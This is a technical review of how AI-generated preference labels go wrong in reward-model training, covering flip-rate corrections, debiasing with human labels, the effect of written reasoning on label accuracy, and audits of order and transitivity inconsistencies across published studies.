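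However, their estimator couldn't have detected the length-biased labeller. It predicts the flip rate from features such as the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in length, but they deliberately left out which response is longer. A pair whose better response is longer can therefore have the same features as a pair whose better response is shorter, and the estimator would assign both the same flip rate.

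Even with the missing feature added, the labels alone could not separate true preferences from labelling errors. If 42% of labels favour the shorter response, the true preference for it could be 0.9 with 60% of labels flipped, or 0.1 with 40% flipped. Both give exactly 0.42, so more labels from the same labeller can't distinguish them. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the estimated flip rates converge to the right values if the preferences are right. These guarantees don't remove the ambiguity, because each assumes that the other quantity is already correct. Determining which explanation is true requires information from outside the AI labels.

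### Many AI labels and a few human ones

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, settle it with a small set of human labels. The labeller also judges the pairs that people have judged, so the developer can measure how far the training loss under AI labels differs from the loss under human labels. Training then minimises

AI-label loss on the large set − (AI-label loss − human-label loss on the small set)

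A simplified example uses shares of labels instead of losses. Over 10,000 comparisons, the labeller prefers the shorter response 42% of the time. On 500 similar comparisons with human labels, the labeller prefers it 43% of the time and people prefer it 90% of the time. The measured bias is −47 points, and subtracting it from 42% gives an estimate that people would prefer the shorter response in 89% of the 10,000 comparisons. The calculation doesn't require knowing a flip rate or what caused the errors.

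The method requires several conditions:

- Both sets draw on the same kinds of prompt, and the human labels count as correct.
- The human-labelled set covers every kind of response in the AI-labelled set. If the responses come from different models, the developer weights each human-labelled pair by how much more likely it would be in the AI-labelled set, and these weights can't be too extreme.
- In the DPO version, human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the true reward.

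Under some further technical conditions, the bound on the lost reward shrinks in proportion to

√(v / N) + √(vν / n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human ones, v the complexity of the model, and ν the rate at which the labeller and people disagree. The labeller's bias no longer sets a permanent floor under the error, but only more human labels or a better labeller can reduce the middle term. Roughly speaking, 1,000 human labels and a labeller that disagrees with people 10% of the time contribute as much error there as 10,000 human labels would with a labeller that always disagreed.

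Pooling human and synthetic labels without correction dilutes the bias without removing it. In the length example, if a fraction h of the labels are human, the average preference is 0.9h + 0.42(1 − h), which exceeds 0.5 and gives the right order only if h is above one sixth. If 10% of the labels were human, the order would stay reversed however large the dataset grew.

Xia and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation, using a labeller they had altered to favour longer summaries. The labeller agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred the trained policy's summary to a reference summary.

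| Share of trusted labels | Pooled, Claude judge | Corrected, Claude judge | Pooled, GPT judge | Corrected, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied both the trusted labels and the verdicts in the Claude columns, so the experiment tests correction towards another model's preferences. The GPT judge wasn't used in training, and by its verdicts the gain at 5% is well within the margin of error. A second method from the same work, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, did worse than pooling at 30% according to the GPT judge (63.5% against 68.8%).

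Full correction can also lose to no correction at all, because a small human sample measures the bias poorly. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, analyse the trade-off for each step of training. Let B be the labeller's bias, n the number of human labels in the step, and a the strength of the correction, from 0 for none to 1 for full. With abundant AI labels and the best use of them, the expected squared error is

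(1 − a)²B² + a²S / n

where S measures how much the human labels vary in ways that the AI labels don't predict. Full correction removes the bias but always leaves S / n, however many AI labels there are. It beats using AI labels alone only when n is greater than S / B².

For example, if B² = 1 and S = 100, full correction and no correction break even at 100 human labels. With 25 labels, full correction has an error of 4, no correction has an error of 1, and the best strength, a = 0.2, has an error of 0.8. With 400 labels, full correction has an error of 0.25, and the best strength, a = 0.8, has an error of 0.2. Pooling fixes a at the human share of the data, so a dataset with 20% human labels keeps 80% of the bias however accurate the labeller is. Frankel and colleagues instead adjust the strength during training.

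The formula also implies that correction helps most with the worst labellers. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) found this pattern in image generation, where correcting synthetic labels gave the largest gains when those labels matched human preferences least.

There is probably a limit to how many human labels any correction can save. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result about evaluations in which one language model grades another's answers. If the grader is only as accurate as the model it grades, correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. This result is about measuring a model's accuracy, not training a reward model, but it is discouraging for developers whose labeller is no stronger than their policy.

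### How well models generalise from noisy labels

The flip-rate arithmetic assumes pairs like those in the training data and as many labels as needed. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyze how often a model misranks new pairs after limited training. In their analysis, the model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around two directions, one for each correct choice. Random label flips weaken the training signal but don't change its average direction, so the boundary between the clusters stays roughly where it should be.

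If the clusters are tight and well separated, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate is nearly one half, and larger datasets move that limit closer to one half. With looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are and ε is the flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% therefore requires at least nine times as much data. Near one half, the error rises almost linearly towards that of random guessing.

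Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. Im and Li trained it on two sets of statements about an AI's dispositions, one on willingness to make acausal trades and one on a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's representations separated the two sides of the first set much more clearly, and accuracy on that set withstood higher rates of flipped labels. A smaller Llama model separated both sets less well, and its accuracy withstood less label noise.

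Errors that fall mainly on close calls are fairly harmless. Im and Li analysed labels that become less reliable as the true difference in quality shrinks, and got nearly the same guarantees as for random flips. They add that if each example has its own flip rate, the theorem applies with the average rate. This can hold only when the rates are unrelated to the features the model learns from. The length-biased labeller has an average rate of 30%, below one half, and still reverses the order of many pairs.

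Clear preferences speed up learning too. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. This lost reward is at most proportional to E^(1/(3 − 2α)), where E is the reward model's squared error and α measures how clear the preferences are guaranteed to be, from 0 (no guarantee) to 1 (the best response always wins by a wide margin). If E = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0 and 0.001 at α = 1, ignoring constants.

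### Where labels from reasoning traces break the assumptions

A constant flip rate is an implausible assumption for a labeller that reasons before its verdict, because it repeats its mistakes on pairs that share the same features. If every reasoning trace for a pair contains the same mistake, that pair's flip rate is close to 1. Wang and colleagues allow the rate to vary between pairs by setting ε at least as high as the worst pair's rate, but this requires that rate to be below one half.

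The labels also look cleaner than they are, because reasoning pushes their probabilities close to 0 or 1 even for close calls. Such labels would seem ideal by Luo and colleagues' measure, and a reward model would probably learn from them quickly. But it would learn the labeller's preferences, and the bound on lost reward would apply to those preferences.

Revision pairs can fail to meet even the weakest condition, which is an average flip rate below one half. Pairs made from Llama-3.1-70B's revisions of its yes-or-no answers would have failed to meet it. The flip rate of revision pairs also changes as the policy improves, so an estimate made early in training goes out of date.

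In principle, correction with human labels can handle all of these errors, because it measures the labeller's bias without assuming a cause. It is less reliable when the human-labelled pairs differ from the AI-labelled ones. Generative reward models such as GRAM-R² train on human comparisons, and if the developer measures bias on those same comparisons, the labeller will look more accurate than it is on new ones. Filtering causes a similar mismatch if the developer drops AI-labelled pairs on which repeated verdicts disagree but keeps every human-labelled pair, because the bias is then measured on a different mix of pairs from the one used in training. The developer therefore needs human-labelled pairs that the labeller has never trained on, and has to put them through the same prompts, sampling and filters as the AI-labelled pairs.

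## Label accuracy with and without written reasoning

A researcher can test whether reasoning improves labels by having one labeller judge the same pairs twice, once immediately and once after writing out reasons, and comparing how often each set of verdicts matches human choices. Lee and colleagues did this at Google in 2023. They also trained policies on the labels, so their study is a useful baseline even though its models are now old.

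### What the labeller read and wrote

The study covered summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, the team took 3,000 to 4,000 pairs from existing human preference datasets. The labeller was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning.

The labeller received instructions, a post and two summaries of it. The basic instructions were two sentences long. The detailed ones defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like a guide for human annotators. The labeller then gave its preference immediately or, in the version with reasoning, first explained which summary was better. The explanation averaged 61 tokens, about 45 words, and became part of the prompt for the preference.

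The software presented the summaries in both orders and averaged the labeller's probabilities. If the labeller gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.7 when A comes second, the label for A is 0.8. If the labeller always gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, A gets 0.9 and then 0.1. These average to 0.5, which removes the bias but doesn't indicate which summary is better.

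The table shows labeller agreement, in percent, without and then with reasoning. An "example" is a solved comparison included in the prompt.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no examples | 76.1 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 69.1 | 69.4 → 70.6 |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4 → 78.0 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 70.1 |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2 → 77.4 | 67.6 → 67.4 | 71.5 → 69.9 |
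| Detailed, two examples | 76.3 → 76.8 | 67.3 → 67.4 | 71.6 → 69.2 |

Reasoning raised agreement on summaries under all four prompts, by an average of 0.9 points. It made little difference to agreement on helpfulness and lowered agreement on harmlessness by an average of 0.7 points. Only the summary results clearly support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning generally improves agreement. With samples of this size, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8 points. Using the same pairs with and without reasoning makes the differences somewhat more precise, but many of them could still be due to chance.

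On harmlessness, solved examples raised agreement when the labeller answered at once and lowered it slightly when the labeller reasoned first. The best prompt, at 72.1%, was the basic one with two examples and no reasoning. Perhaps the task required little reasoning. In one of the team's examples, a user wants to put ransomware on someone's computer. One response explains how to take control of the machine, and the other describes what ransomware is. The first is obviously more harmful, whereas judging a summary requires checking it against the post.

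The labeller's written reasoning can also contain mistakes. In one Reddit post, the user feared losing a girlfriend who had not yet started college. The labeller marked down one of the two summaries, which mentioned her "lack of college graduation", for claiming that she had graduated. It did not repeat this mistake on the same pair when the prompt included a solved example. Over the whole test, however, adding the example lowered agreement from 78.0% to 77.4%.

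The labeller's size affected accuracy far more than reasoning did. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S on 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. The 15.3-point gap between the largest and smallest models is more than ten times the biggest gain from reasoning. The team compared reasoning with immediate verdicts only on the largest model, so the study can't show whether small labellers benefit more from reasoning.

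### AI labels against human labels

The team then trained reward models and policies from PaLM 2 XS, using either AI or human labels. For each task, the AI labels came from the prompt with the highest agreement. Human evaluators compared the policies' summaries and helpful replies with those of the starting model. For harmlessness, they rated each response separately, because many responses were equally safe.

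In the table, reward-model accuracy is the percentage of held-out human choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The policy result is the percentage of comparisons that the policy won against the starting model or, for harmlessness, the percentage of its responses rated harmless.

| Task | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
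|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 | 73 | 71 |
| Helpfulness | 76.0 | 67.8 | 64 | 63 |
| Harmlessness | 72.1 | 69.7 | 76 | 88 |

Evaluators comparing the two policies preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, so neither kind of label had a clear advantage on these tasks. On harmlessness, the starting model scored 64%, and the policy trained on AI labels scored 12 points higher than the other policy. Written reasoning did not contribute to this result, because the labels came from the basic prompt with two examples.

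Longer text accounts for part of the trained policies' improvement over the starting model. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 for the policy trained on AI labels and 161 for the one trained on human labels. The team fitted a model that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates at equal length. For summaries, the win rates fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels, which removed more than half of each policy's lead. For helpful replies, both win rates became 61%.

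Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A summarisation policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

On every task, reward models trained on AI labels matched human choices less often than those trained on human labels, with a gap of eight points on helpfulness. Policies trained with the AI-label reward models still performed about as well or better. Part of the accuracy gap is unsurprising because the held-out choices came from the same datasets as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on human labels could learn the annotators' habits along with their standards.

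### Better labels, a less accurate reward model and a better policy

In a further experiment, which had a puzzling result, the team trained two summarisation policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, changing only the labeller's prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Basic prompt, no reasoning | Detailed prompt, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller agreement | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Reward-model accuracy | 77.9 | 74.2 |
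| Wins against the starting model | 63 | 67 |
| Wins against each other | 41 | 59 |
| Wins against each other, equal length | 45 | 55 |

Labels written with reasoning matched human preferences more often than labels written without it, but the reward model trained on them matched those preferences less often. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained with this less accurate reward model. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is related to its usefulness but doesn't reliably measure it, and that the real test is to train a policy and have people judge the results.

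Overconfident labels may explain both reversals. Bai and colleagues found in Constitutional AI that a reasoning trace pushes the label towards 0 or 1. A reward model trained on such labels learns little about which pairs were close, which could make it less accurate. It also learns to set scores further apart. Lee and colleagues kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model fixed, so larger score gaps move the policy further. If the policy still had room to improve, moving further could have helped it more than the loss of accuracy hurt it. Testing this conjecture would require training both policies until they had drifted equally far, then comparing them.

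The result is also weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the two prompts differed in their instructions as well. The detailed instructions alone raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.4%, about two thirds of the total gain. Nobody trained a policy on labels from the detailed prompt without reasoning, so the 59% win rate can't be attributed to either change alone.

Chance may also have affected the result. A policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main evaluation and 67% of the time in this one. That four-point difference is as large as the one between the two prompts. The 59% result is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation in which summaries the evaluators saw, not for variation between training runs. The team trained one policy for each prompt.

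Results with the smallest labeller raise further doubts about whether agreement with people predicts the quality of the trained policy. Labels from PaLM 2 XS agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. A policy trained on them still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly less often than the 71% with labels from PaLM 2 L. At equal length, both win rates were 59%. If two more points of agreement were enough to produce a 59% win rate, a loss of 15 points should have made the policy much worse.

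Soft labels are a likely explanation. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, and averaging the two orders gives these pairs labels near 0.5. A reward model learns almost nothing from such labels, but the agreement measure still rounds them to a winner and counts many as wrong. If the rounded labels matched people's choices half the time, the remaining labels must have matched about 79% of the time to give 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives about 84% for PaLM 2 L, which chose the same position for 18% of pairs. On this estimate, the labels that the reward models could learn from differed by only about five points in their agreement with people.

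### When reasoning loses information

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. During training, PaLM 2 XS rated each of the policy's responses from 1 to 10 without written reasoning, and the software averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Evaluators preferred this policy 60% of the time (56% at equal length) to one trained through a reward model on labels from the same small model. The team suggests this was because the labeller's judgments reached the policy directly and there was no reward model to go out of date as the policy changed. The weighted average may also have helped, because it keeps information that a single rating loses.

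*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how such averages interact with reasoning in GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, scored both responses in one prompt, or chose between them, either after writing a brief explanation or without one. The test data were RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous.

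Averaging a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can preserve a slight preference that the most likely score misses. Suppose a model gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives response B a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6. The most likely score for both is 7, so they tie. The averages are 7.4 and 6.7, so A wins. If the model writes an explanation first, it may give both a 7 with near certainty, and the slight preference for A disappears.

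When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses, writing an explanation reduced the standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table gives RewardBench accuracy, in percent, without and then with reasoning. All the figures use averages.

| Model | One response at a time | Both scored together | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 → 87.4 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
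| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 → 72.7 | 76.8 → 72.1 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 → 63.8 | 71.0 → 68.1 | 59.1 → 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 → 64.6 | 70.8 → 70.5 | 48.8 → 69.7 |

Reasoning lowered overall accuracy for every model that gave scores, although GPT-4o lost less than a point. Counting MT-Bench and each RewardBench category separately, scores given without reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. When models scored responses one at a time, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average. The gain was only 1.4 points when the most likely score was used instead of an average of the possible scores. Most of the harm from reasoning therefore came from losing finer differences that only an average can record.

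Reasoning helped all three small models choose between two responses, raising their accuracy by 5 to 21 points. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing responses is more demanding, so small models gain more from reasoning than they lose when it narrows their verdicts. GPT-4o did not need reasoning on RewardBench, but writing an explanation raised its accuracy on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3%.

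The type of task alone doesn't determine whether reasoning improves accuracy. On RewardBench's maths and coding pairs, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between two solutions, but lowered it from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored each solution separately. Reasoning presumably had the same chance of finding an error in both formats. But when a model scores solutions separately and its reasoning misses the error, it may give both the same score, whereas the probabilities it produces without reasoning can still reflect slight uncertainty.

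Preference labels usually come from a choice between two responses, so the last column of the table matters most for reward models. It suggests that a short explanation helps a weak labeller a lot but a strong one little, which fits the small gains Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2 L. On RewardBench, all three small models were most accurate when they scored each response alone without reasoning, so developers who can afford only a small labeller could use this method and turn each pair of scores into a preference label.

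These results concern brief explanations that models gave when prompted. Training a judge to reason can raise accuracy much more. For example, Saha and colleagues' EvalPlanner was clearly more accurate on RewardBench than a version trained to give only verdicts.

### Judging research proposals

Labellers can check a maths solution, but no calculation can show which of two research plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers covering each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

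The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, selected because one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This selection was necessary because the raw judgments were noisy. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Confident preferences after discussion matched 68% of the time.

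The team estimates human accuracy at 77% on the final set. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team simulated one. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and treated the proposal with the higher score as preferred. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison.

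Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, and the worst model matched them on about 41%. More reasoning seemed to help Fable 5. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. Baig and colleagues also varied the effort of four other leading models, and none improved in both formats.

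With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill at the task. Its improvement in two formats is somewhat better evidence, although both formats used the same pairs. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

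The researchers' discussions suggest why reasoning has limited value here. About 17% of their disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, which a careful written analysis could prevent. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of a proposal's importance, novelty or practicality. Rereading the proposal wouldn't settle either kind of disagreement. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past judgments, the models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour.

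Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that this consideration decided 42% of their verdicts on same-question pairs. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

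These 18 pairs resemble preference data more closely than the other 74, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The mistake would usually do less harm in preference data, where a response that answers the prompt is normally the better one. It is still systematic, and Fable 5 made it even at the highest effort setting.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 apparently wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time and better tools, both might have scored higher.

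## Consistency of labels across repeated and reordered questions

A consistency audit can find labelling errors without reference labels, which can be harder to get than the verdicts they are meant to check. Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers to settle 92 pairs of proposals. In a consistency audit, the auditor asks a labeller the same question again in another form and looks for contradictions. If the labeller prefers the 16:15 answer when that answer comes first, and the 16:05 answer when the order is reversed, the auditor can tell that one verdict must be wrong without knowing when the train arrives. Passing the audit proves much less than failing it, because a labeller can give the same wrong verdict every time.

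### Swapping the two responses

Order inconsistency means that a verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured it in 13 models with a test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. Each model judged all 15 pairs of answers to every question in both orders and could declare a tie. A pair counts as inconsistent unless the model picks the same answer both times or declares a tie both times.

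In the easy version of SAGE, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the differences in quality are small. The hard version is closer to the comparisons a reward model makes in reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent pairs.

| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
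| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent model on both versions. It also looks more consistent than people, but the comparison is unfair because the human rate includes ordinary disagreement between two people, whereas each model is compared with itself. The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions, and the team gave the two orders to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. A fairer test would give each order to a different model.

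Suppose a labeller never declares a tie and changes its choice on 25% of pairs when their order is swapped. A developer who asks once per pair, in random order, gets the wrong label for half of those, or 12.5% of all pairs, plus any pairs the labeller gets wrong in both orders. Asking in both orders and averaging, as Lee and colleagues did, gives most of the inconsistent pairs labels near 0.5 but takes twice as many queries. A fixed correction for position would need only one query per pair but would be harder to get right, because the direction of the bias can differ between models. On pairs where the choice depended on position, Lee and colleagues' largest PaLM 2 labeller chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the two smaller versions chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

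The verdicts of models from 2026 still depend on the order in which answers are shown. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models released in 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs with the same answer and the same advertisement, where only the position of the advertisement differed. When the order of the pair was swapped, the most stable model failed to mirror its verdict on 24% of comparisons, and the average was 31%. Counterfactual pairs are also meant to differ in only one respect, so a developer who uses a labeller to check narrow edits should expect many of its verdicts to depend on order.

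A model's overall accuracy can be stable even when many of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models choose between long answers to questions, then swapped the order of the answers. Accuracy against human preferences changed by at most two percentage points. Many more verdicts may have changed, because if 15% go from right to wrong and another 15% go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. An audit therefore has to compare the verdicts on each pair to find how many changed.

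### Scores that contradict verdicts

A labeller can also score each response separately. A score-comparison conflict occurs when the scores disagree with the direct comparison, for example when response A gets a 3 and response B a 4 but the labeller prefers A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also counts a conflict when two responses get equal scores and the labeller prefers one of them. This happens easily on a five-point scale, where two good answers of different quality may both get a 4.

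The same study measured non-transitivity, where verdicts on several pairs don't fit any single ranking. In the simplest case, the labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The definition also covers inconsistent ties, such as when the labeller judges A tied with B and B tied with C, but prefers A to C.

Wang and colleagues' method, TrustJudge, addresses both problems by keeping the labeller's probabilities. To score a response, it averages the scores on a 100-point scale, weighting each by its probability. To compare two responses, it adds up each outcome's probabilities from both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the labeller gives A a probability of 0.90 and B 0.05 when A comes first, but A 0.40 and B 0.55 when B comes first. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts differ. TrustJudge picks A because its total is 1.30, compared with 0.60 for B.

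The table shows the percentage of pairs with a score-comparison conflict and the percentage of groups of five responses with at least one violation of transitivity.

| Judge | Conflicts, five-point scores | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Non-transitive groups, usual method | Non-transitive groups, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 29.2 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 23.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
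| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

The group figures depend on group size, because a group of five contains ten sets of three, and a violation in any one of them is enough to count the whole group as inconsistent. With groups of four, the usual method's rate for Llama-3.1-70B was 7.2%.

TrustJudge improved consistency far more than accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, it removed about 70% of the non-transitive groups, but the share of comparisons that matched the reference rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Part of that gain may come simply from TrustJudge producing fewer ties, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner.

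Finer scores seemed to make better training data. The team had a model score responses to 5,000 questions, turned the scores into preference pairs, and trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy on them with DPO. Replacing ordinary five-point scores with 100-point probabilistic ones raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test judged by GPT-4o, from 20.9% to 24.2%. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 19.1% to 20.5%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. A Qwen2.5-7B policy showed a similar pattern.

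### Where circular preferences come from

Most of the transitivity violations in *TrustJudge* involved ties, and the usual method records a tie whenever swapping the order of the two responses changes the verdict. Order inconsistency therefore creates many of the apparent contradictions between pairs.

The SAGE results support the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. Every order-inconsistent pair requires at least one change. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25.0% of 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes needed per question, or more than 90%. For people, order inconsistency accounts for 4.98 of 6.52 changes, or about three quarters. The larger remainder is unsurprising because different people, with different standards, judged the pairs.

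Some violations of transitivity involving ties aren't mistakes. If three summaries deserve scores of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, a labeller that can't detect a difference of 0.3 will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefer the third to the first.

Labels can also form true circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Jahan and colleagues asked their three models to pick a winner every time and reported violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Low rates are weak evidence of good judgment, because three pairs can be decided in eight ways and only two of those are circles, so a labeller that guesses at random avoids a circle three times out of four.

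A reward model gives each response a single number, so it can't reproduce a circle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If it trains on one hard label for each of these pairs, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The labels are wasted because they don't help the model learn which response is best, but they don't favour the wrong one. A labeller that consistently prefers longer answers produces no circles but does more damage, because its labels train the model to favour length.

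### Does reasoning make verdicts more consistent?

Evidence on whether reasoning makes labels more consistent is mixed. Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, at three settings and found that its verdicts became somewhat more consistent as effort increased. In *TrustJudge*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 gave scores that conflicted with its own comparisons on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics eroded its ability to judge. The first experiment is better evidence about reasoning itself because it varies only the amount of reasoning, but it covers a single model.

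Fixing the criteria in advance had a clearer effect. Feng and colleagues had models write one scoring guide per question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. Order inconsistency fell by 16% relative to judging without a guide, and the number of changes needed to produce a ranking fell by 11%. The team concludes that models otherwise change their standards from pair to pair. For example, a labeller might reward brevity when one answer is too long and detail when another is too short. EvalPlanner, the judge that Saha and colleagues trained to plan its evaluation before reading the responses, should benefit in the same way. However, a fixed guide also makes labellers apply bad criteria, such as friendliness, more consistently.

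### An audit of dollar valuations

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether LLMs' answers to two kinds of question fit a single scale of value. The questions were about what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They didn't test pairs of written responses, so their effect sizes don't carry over to preference labels.

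One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other described two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose a model answers the first kind by saying that someone would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $250 and up to $380 for another that costs $310. The first flight is worth $50 more than its price to that person and the second $70 more, so the second could cost $20 more before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers the second kind of question with "$10 less", that answer implies the person prefers the first flight, which contradicts the earlier answers.

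Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered 300 such questions 15 times each. The two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. No single set of values reproduced any model's answers across all the tests.

Ford and colleagues split each answer into three parts:

answer = value on the best single scale + persistent discrepancy + random variation

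Repeating a question and averaging the answers reduces only the random variation. The discrepancy that comes from the form of the question remains. Conflicts between scores and comparisons in *TrustJudge* and SAGE suggest that preference labels behave similarly. On the hard version of SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores matched its direct comparisons on only 33% of pairs, though tied scores may account for many of the mismatches. If preference labels do behave this way, a dataset that mixes verdicts from comparisons with verdicts derived from separate scores would give the reward model two partly incompatible scales to fit.

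### Close pairs and far pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that inconsistency occurs mainly when two texts are close in quality, which makes the inconsistency rates less worrying than if they were the same for all pairs. They used 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. Six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-3-12B, judged pairs in both orders.

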